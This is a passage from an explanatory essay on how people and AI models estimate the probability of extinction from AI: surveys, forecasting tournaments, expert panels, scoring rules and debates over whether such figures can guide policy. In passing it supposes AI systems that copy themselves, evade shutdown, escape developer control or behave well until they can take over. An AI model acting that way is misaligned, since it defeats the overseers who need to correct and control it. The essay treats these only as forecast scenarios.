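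That is a good reply to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it is less reassuring about the 5% median itself. The lowest option on that scale was described as "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who had thought so little about the matter gave the same median as the whole group. For many of them, 5% may have been a way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety research. AI Impacts says its results should be treated as rough estimates, useful mainly for refuting the claim that nobody in the field is worried. The October 2025 *FAQ* described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon".

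Another complaint, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which drew on thousands of written answers, reported that researchers did not write about extinction when they could describe their worries in their own words. Those answers are compatible with the survey estimates, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still, when asked what worries them, write about disinformation, which is already happening. An open question shows what is on people's minds but can't supply a probability.

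Who is asked can affect the answer as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question from people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, so the sample may not account for the whole difference.

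### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute unexpectedly found a much larger effect when it surveyed members of the public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw the odds of very unlikely events and then gave their answer as "1 in" some number. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a gap of nearly the same size, almost six orders of magnitude, for extinction risk from AI.

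One explanation is anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards numbers they have just seen. Someone answering in percentages thinks of whole numbers from 1 to 99, so they express "very unlikely" as 1% or 5%. Someone who has just read about one-in-a-million accidents has a different idea of what counts as small. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with examples of tiny probabilities (0.0003% for death by lightning) and another group odds with examples of ordinary ones (1 in 6 for a roll of a die).

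Most respondents probably had no number in mind and formed one from the information in the question, so the lower number is not good evidence of what the public believes. That number, 1 in 15 million, is for extinction from every cause. The superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, which is some 650 times higher.

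An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the change of format would affect experts less, because most had already formed views, and that superforecasters handle odds more fluently. Another commenter pointed out that the effect on the public is nearly a millionfold, so a much smaller effect on experts could still be large. If the change lowered the experts' answers only a thousandfold, a 3% risk would become 1 in 33,000. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," says Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

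### A tournament with prizes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Over four stages, participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. They could earn money by persuading others.

"Extinction" here meant a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' figure comes from only 29 people, because most of the 80 experts specialised in other fields.

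Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when the event is human extinction. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used a method called reciprocal scoring. Suppose Dana thinks the risk is 10% but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5%. She records both numbers, and her payment depends on how close the second is to the superforecasters' median. If the median is 0.4%, she does well, whether or not extinction later occurs. The hope is that people who can predict what other careful forecasters will say are also good at predicting events, and there is some evidence of this for short-range questions.

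Participants who scored well in this way gave lower risks. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for AI experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. This would support the lower figures if the score measured good judgement, but the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belonged to a fairly small social circle and had spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have done better because they knew each other.

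The expert sample also leaned toward effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risks as a priority. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, so participants who had no figure in mind could easily take one from the reading.

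Few people changed their minds. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. The other team members were "mostly anonymous usernames". The two groups might have moved closer together if they had been able to discuss their views better, and the institute's next project gave them a chance to do that.

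### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried group were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

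Before eight weeks of argument, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% and the worried group's was 25%. Lohn tried to explain the disagreement between these groups with Belief and Plausibility. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had narrowed surprisingly little, from 250-fold to about 167-fold. The size of the gap doesn't show how far experts usually disagree, because the institute had picked people from the two ends of the range of opinion.

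The disagreement doesn't seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute judged that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's main argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The participants also couldn't find a near-term event that would settle the matter. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1% and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Weighting both outcomes by their probability, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

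Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar odds of a broader set of very bad outcomes, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. They also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

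The definition also affected the answers here. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%. That gap is much smaller as a ratio (32 to 1 instead of 167 to 1) but larger in percentage points (31 instead of 20), so a headline could present the experts as either closer together or further apart on this question.

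### A standing panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. It also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys.

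In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' forecasts for two scenarios. If progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 1%. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The higher figures are therefore more relevant to anyone who expects faster progress than the panel did. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050,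 so their low figures for catastrophe don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

In an earlier question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked the panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The question asked how the panel would answer, and a panellist could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it was. Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025 and the institute corrected the wording.

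The mistake doesn't affect the catastrophe figures, but it limits how they can be used. To check whether the experts' overall 2% fits with their 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, one would want to know how probable they think each future is, which the vote-share question didn't measure.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' own forecasts of AI risk on a dashboard called AIRO. Every week four models search the web, choose what to read and submit probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The published figure is the median of the four. The method costs little and isn't limited by forecasters' fatigue, so the institute can ask about many events and dates. It also has some reason to take the answers seriously,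 because a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July.

The tournament, the panel and AIRO all used a threshold of 10% of humanity, so their medians can be compared.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
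| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, but the experts' figure for 2100 is less than half what it was. The drop is weak evidence of growing confidence, because the two figures come from different groups of experts. The tournament's sample was small and drew heavily on effective altruists, while the panel is ten times larger and includes many economists.

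The models' row is very close to that of the 2022 experts. This may be a coincidence, but the 2022 medians are on the web, where the models can retrieve them, and probably in their training data too. If the models' figures come from published forecasts, AIRO is partly a summary of older opinions and can't count as separate confirmation of them. Later models could also draw on AIRO's own figures, which are now online.

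*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) offers more direct evidence of borrowing. In November 2026 Kauk put the first AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times each and without web access. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers' 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

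Some of the results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. This may be because the more capable models' estimates reflect a better understanding of AI, or because their developers trained them differently. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to test whether its answer stays the same.

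AIRO launched with two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Both companies decide how their models talk about AI risk, and both have an interest in what the public believes about it. There is no sign that either has tuned its models to give a convenient number. But the models' estimates range from 1.5% by 2050 for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from evidence and how much from training.

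### Formal elicitation

Engineers and risk analysts have developed formal procedures for getting probabilities from experts for events with little or no record, such as the failure of a new reactor design. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to the most famous expert.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts in that area divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That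 figure fell to 12% if organisations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

That is far higher than the panel's 0.3% by the same year, probably mostly because "catastrophic" is defined more loosely here. It could mean a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths, whereas the panel's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. The five-level scale may also have pushed the figures up, since an expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the probability evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that biases may have inflated the answers, and they caution that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

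Formal elicitation works better on a narrower event. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Anyone can run that test to find out which estimate applies.

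Recorded reasons also help readers update a forecast. The forecasters who played down AI risk in 2022 argued, among other things, that progress might stall without new breakthroughs and that people would not hand AI control of critical systems. A reader can judge which of those arguments have held up and adjust the forecast. Amodei gave his 25% without reasons, so nobody else can work out whether later events should raise or lower it.

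Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed a method that weights experts' estimates by how well they do on a test. The experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows and they don't. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. The analyst then scores them on calibration (whether about nine in ten of their ranges contain the true value) and on how narrow their ranges are. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and those with very poor calibration may get none.

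Suppose Mei's ranges contain the truth on nine out of ten test questions and Tom's on only four. On the real question, Mei says 1% and Tom says 20%. A simple average gives 10.5%. If Mei gets nine times Tom's weight because of her test results, the combined figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. In the headline figures from AI Impacts, the tournament, the panel and the Delphi study, every expert has equal weight, so an overconfident answer counts as much as a careful one.

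Cooke's method is difficult to apply to extinction because suitable test questions are hard to find. An analyst could ask AI experts about next year's chip sales or benchmark scores and weight them by how well they answered. This would favor people who follow the industry closely, who may not be the ones who best understand what a superintelligence would do.

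## Whether a probability of extinction can be checked

Cooke's method needs test questions from other subjects because nobody can test an expert on extinction itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue from five premises that governments should not act on extinction probabilities at all. They object to governments restricting AI because of these forecasts, but not in principle to companies using them privately or to putting a probability on a unique event.

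1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and a bare probability isn't one.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a trusted model, or by having a good record.
3. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases.
4. Nobody has a trusted model of how likely it is.
5. Nobody can build up a record that shows skill at forecasting it.

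To support the first premise, they imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Everyone would ask for the evidence and would disregard the number without it. They think the same standard should apply when a government stops a company from releasing an AI model for anyone to download and use.

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that officials often can't wait for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a freezing night damaged its seals. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100, although they had no large trials to go on. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers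 were about right. But they were judging a machine they had built and flown, and nobody can yet do that with superintelligence.

Price also puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a possible disaster, and argues that the worse the disaster would be, the more certain they must be. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to restrict other people. A government can follow both principles for a while by paying for research into a danger without banning anything, but the principles conflict when the only precaution that would work is a restriction.

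### Past cases and models

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different class might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

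Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied that forecasters can do useful work without a clear reference class. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators said it would not. The combined forecast of Metaculus users rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. That was a good forecast, but forecasters could draw on many past invasions. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for political events, and they think extinction by AI is much less like anything in the historical record.

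Scott Alexander agrees that there is no proper reference class but draws a different lesson in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. In his view, the hundred or so major inventions that humanity has survived suggest a risk of about 0%. The dozen or so cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its less intelligent ancestor, such as *Homo erectus* after *Homo habilis*, suggest about 100%, because the ancestor died out every time. If neither comparison is any good, "nothing has ever killed everyone before" is no better a basis for a figure than the fate of *Homo habilis*.

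A model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to work out what size of asteroid would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, people have modelled parts of the problem, such as how much computing power human-level AI might need, using rough guesses about the brain. Those models don't help estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

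Hickman answers that a solid estimate of a very unlikely danger is less useful to a government than a rich set of speculative arguments about a larger one. This is a fair point about where to spend research money, but it doesn't meet the demand in the first premise, because it still gives a citizen who finds the arguments too speculative no reason to accept the number.

### What follows if the figures are unreliable

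Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that. A claim that a policy will raise the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about extinction, and no more past cases support it than support Hubinger's forecast. Hickman raised the same problem by asking how much the policy would raise the risk.

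Their argument is stronger when they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. But they add that these policies should be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A long pause in development would fail that test, since it would be expensive and pointless if the risk were negligible, yet it might save everyone if the risk were 10%. The reader suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Carrying on as usual might fail that test, so a government that doesn't know the risk can't choose between policies by testing them only against the low end.

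Alexander calls the inference from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would be worried even though they had no data on what such ships do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy outright. Alexander's own rule, which is to give 50% to any statement one knows nothing about, can produce inconsistent probabilities. A person who knew nothing about AI could give 50% each to extinction, a golden age and nothing much happening, which adds up to 150%.

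The figures may also be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. Election forecasters who leaned towards incumbents would find out within a few elections, but extinction forecasters have no series of outcomes that would reveal a bias.

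### Scoring a forecast of extinction

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier rule, which takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome and squares it:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain gets 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Forecasters trust the rule because, over many forecasts, people get the best average score by stating what they really believe, but the rule doesn't work for forecasts of extinction.

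| Forecast of extinction | Score if humanity survives | Score if humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the true chance of extinction is 10%. A forecast of 10% then has an expected Brier score of 0.090, and a forecast of 0.1% has an expected score of 0.0998. Lower scores are better, so the accurate forecast does better on average. But its advantage comes entirely from the case where extinction happens, and then no one would be left to record the score. If people survive to compare the forecasts, the lower one scores better, and a forecast of zero scores best.

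The difference in scores is also tiny. If humanity survives, the Brier score (the squared forecast error) of a person who said 10% is only about 0.01 worse than that of someone who said almost 0%. A football pundit loses slightly more than that by giving a team a 60% chance of winning instead of 59% when it doesn't win.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that no one could use a forecaster's record on any rare events to identify a forecaster who overestimates them. They imagine a forecaster F, who always states the true probability, and a forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the Brier rule.

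That number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events each gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about 80,000 would be enough. If every event had a true chance below 1%, it would take only about a thousand. An organisation could ask that many questions about freak weather or sudden bankruptcies. The results would show who overestimates the chance of rare events in general, but not who understands superintelligence, so a weaker form of the fifth premise still holds.

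A different rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% about something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. A forecaster might be 60% confident that the risk is one in a million and 40% confident that it is 2.5%. Under both rules, this forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the mean, about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here one in a million, may be closer to what people call a true belief. But a government deciding how much to spend on a precaution needs the mean, because the expected loss depends on it.

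### What a safe decade teaches

Survival is still some evidence. Suppose a person is evenly split between two views: that the risk of extinction is 10% a decade, and that it is 0.1% a decade. Ten years pass safely. The first view gave that a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the first view is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47%.

The person's estimate for the following decade, averaged over both views, falls from 5.05% to 4.79%. It would take 29 safe decades in a row for the person's confidence in the first view to fall below 5%.

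People will learn even less than this if the danger comes only from superintelligence. In a decade when nobody builds it, survival is equally likely under both views, so the person stays at 50%.

Very high figures are easier to check. If a 90% estimate of extinction within the decade and a 0.1% estimate are at first thought equally likely to be right, a decade without extinction would lower the 90% estimate's chance of being right from 50% to about 9%. Human survival to 2036 would hardly reduce the credibility of Hubinger's 10%, but a prediction of near-certain extinction by then would lose most of its credibility.

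### Accuracy on nearer questions

Forecasters might instead earn trust through their record on questions that have since been resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores. Hickman goes further, arguing that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, that is a reason to discount their assurance that AI is all hype.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what later happened in AI.

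| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| High scores on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| High scores on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, and the superforecasters, who also gave the lower odds of extinction, underestimated it more. Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected forecasters of erring in the other direction, by exaggerating the risk from AI. The four outcomes are limited evidence, though, because they are closer to one surprise than to four, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress was bound to miss them all.

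The experts' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included, with the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Expecting fast change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

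The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower odds of long-run catastrophe, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. It can repeat the check when the next batch of questions resolves in 2030. The record so far gives no reason to prefer the AI experts' estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

More recently, Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

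The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

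Forecasters did better at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most had expected no large changes in employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any. Someone can therefore correctly predict how fast AI will improve but misjudge how soon it will have large effects on the world, such as extinction.

These results bear only on the part of a forecast about when powerful AI will arrive. For example, Lena thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives, which makes a 2% chance of both. After underestimating progress for two years, she raises the first number to 60%, and her total rises to 6%. The benchmark scores have given her no reason to change the 10%. Similarly, Todd's comparison is a reason to listen to company leaders about when powerful AI will arrive, but it is no reason to give their views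 extra weight on whether people will be able to control it.

Whether AI kills everyone depends partly on what governments do about it, so a good record of technical predictions covers only some of what a forecaster would need to get right. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed the predictions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo was right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario he helped write, the technical predictions have been roughly on track, but the prediction that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026 was wrong.

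AI forecasters do well on ordinary questions but have a similar weakness. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI progress as an anomaly that both people and machines keep underestimating. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI models did worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which include most questions about AI risk.

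The institute is now trying a computer strategy game, Freeciv, as a testing ground. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it as often as they like. They can then compare a forecast with how often the predicted event happens, which they can't do with real history because it can't be replayed.

### Earlier signs

Another approach is to break the path to extinction into steps and watch for the early ones. The person in the earlier example is split evenly between a risk of 10% a decade and one of 0.1%. People who hold the first view might give a 60% chance that within three years an AI system will escape its developer's control and evade shutdown for a week, while people who hold the second might give 10%. Such an escape would then raise the probability of the first view from 50% to 86%, and three years without one would lower it to 31%. Either result would be much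 stronger evidence than ten years of survival.

Good questions of this kind are hard to find. When the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried participants looked for some, the best candidates were expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two groups. The institute has kept looking. Its expert panel now makes forecasts about smaller disasters, cybercrime losses, and government restrictions on AI models, and its AI forecasters estimate the chance of incidents that reach thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

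Smaller disasters can test a forecast of larger ones when both have the same causes. Small and large asteroid impacts follow the same physics, so a forecaster who expected ten small impacts and saw a thousand would have to reconsider the estimate for large ones too. Nobody knows whether smaller AI disasters are related to extinction in this way. A superintelligence that intended to take over might behave well until it could succeed, in which case a decade without disasters would be poor evidence of safety.

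Faster AI progress seems to be a weak sign of catastrophe by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI forecasters to assume that by March 2027 the best model would score well above their median expectation on an index of general ability. Their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk*, which also splits the risk into steps, concludes that people should spend less effort on when AI will arrive and more on whether alignment is easy, because that best separates dangerous futures from safe ones early on. Whether alignment is easy is probably the right question, but it is much harder to settle than a benchmark score.

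Asking about early warning signs can also reveal a mistake in an estimate before any of the signs appear. Hickman describes a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of having to believe one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's present estimate. The sceptic must either raise the present estimate or lower the one that would follow an attack. This check can't show that an estimate is right, but it takes only a few more questions, which anyone could put to Amodei or Hubinger.

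### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some estimates of catastrophe do come from detailed models, and these have a different weakness. Suppose a scientific report calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

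P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

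It is not pessimistic to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top journals do. Physicists have made such mistakes even when lives were at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

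Particle colliders provide the best-studied examples. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists used astronomical evidence to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

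Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found serious faults in how groups assessing an experiment's risk of destroying the Earth presented their results. One group had written that even an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on that risk left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group withdrew the reassuring language and tightened its calculations, but he knew of no effort to seek new approval for the experiment. Kent also stressed that an upper limit isn't an estimate, since a risk shown to be below 1 in 100,000 could be zero.

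The second group's limit came to two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than two in a billion. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The safety case had relied on Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that only people on surviving planets can observe that their planet survived. Their corrected limit was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held, but the experts who had approved the experiment had missed the flaw.

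This also complicates the calculation about safe decades, because everyone who looks back on a safe decade has survived it, however dangerous it was. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount survival for this reason, but any discount makes it weaker evidence than it was in the Bayes' rule calculation above.

The safety review of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was stronger because it didn't rest on one argument. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. They also argued that any microscopic black holes the collider made would decay almost at once. If they were stable instead, they would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, without visible harm. If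 they were also neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers a possible failure of the one before. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but argued that the review should not settle the question. Some of the claims about the LHC were far more confident than any argument could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the review, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which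 is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

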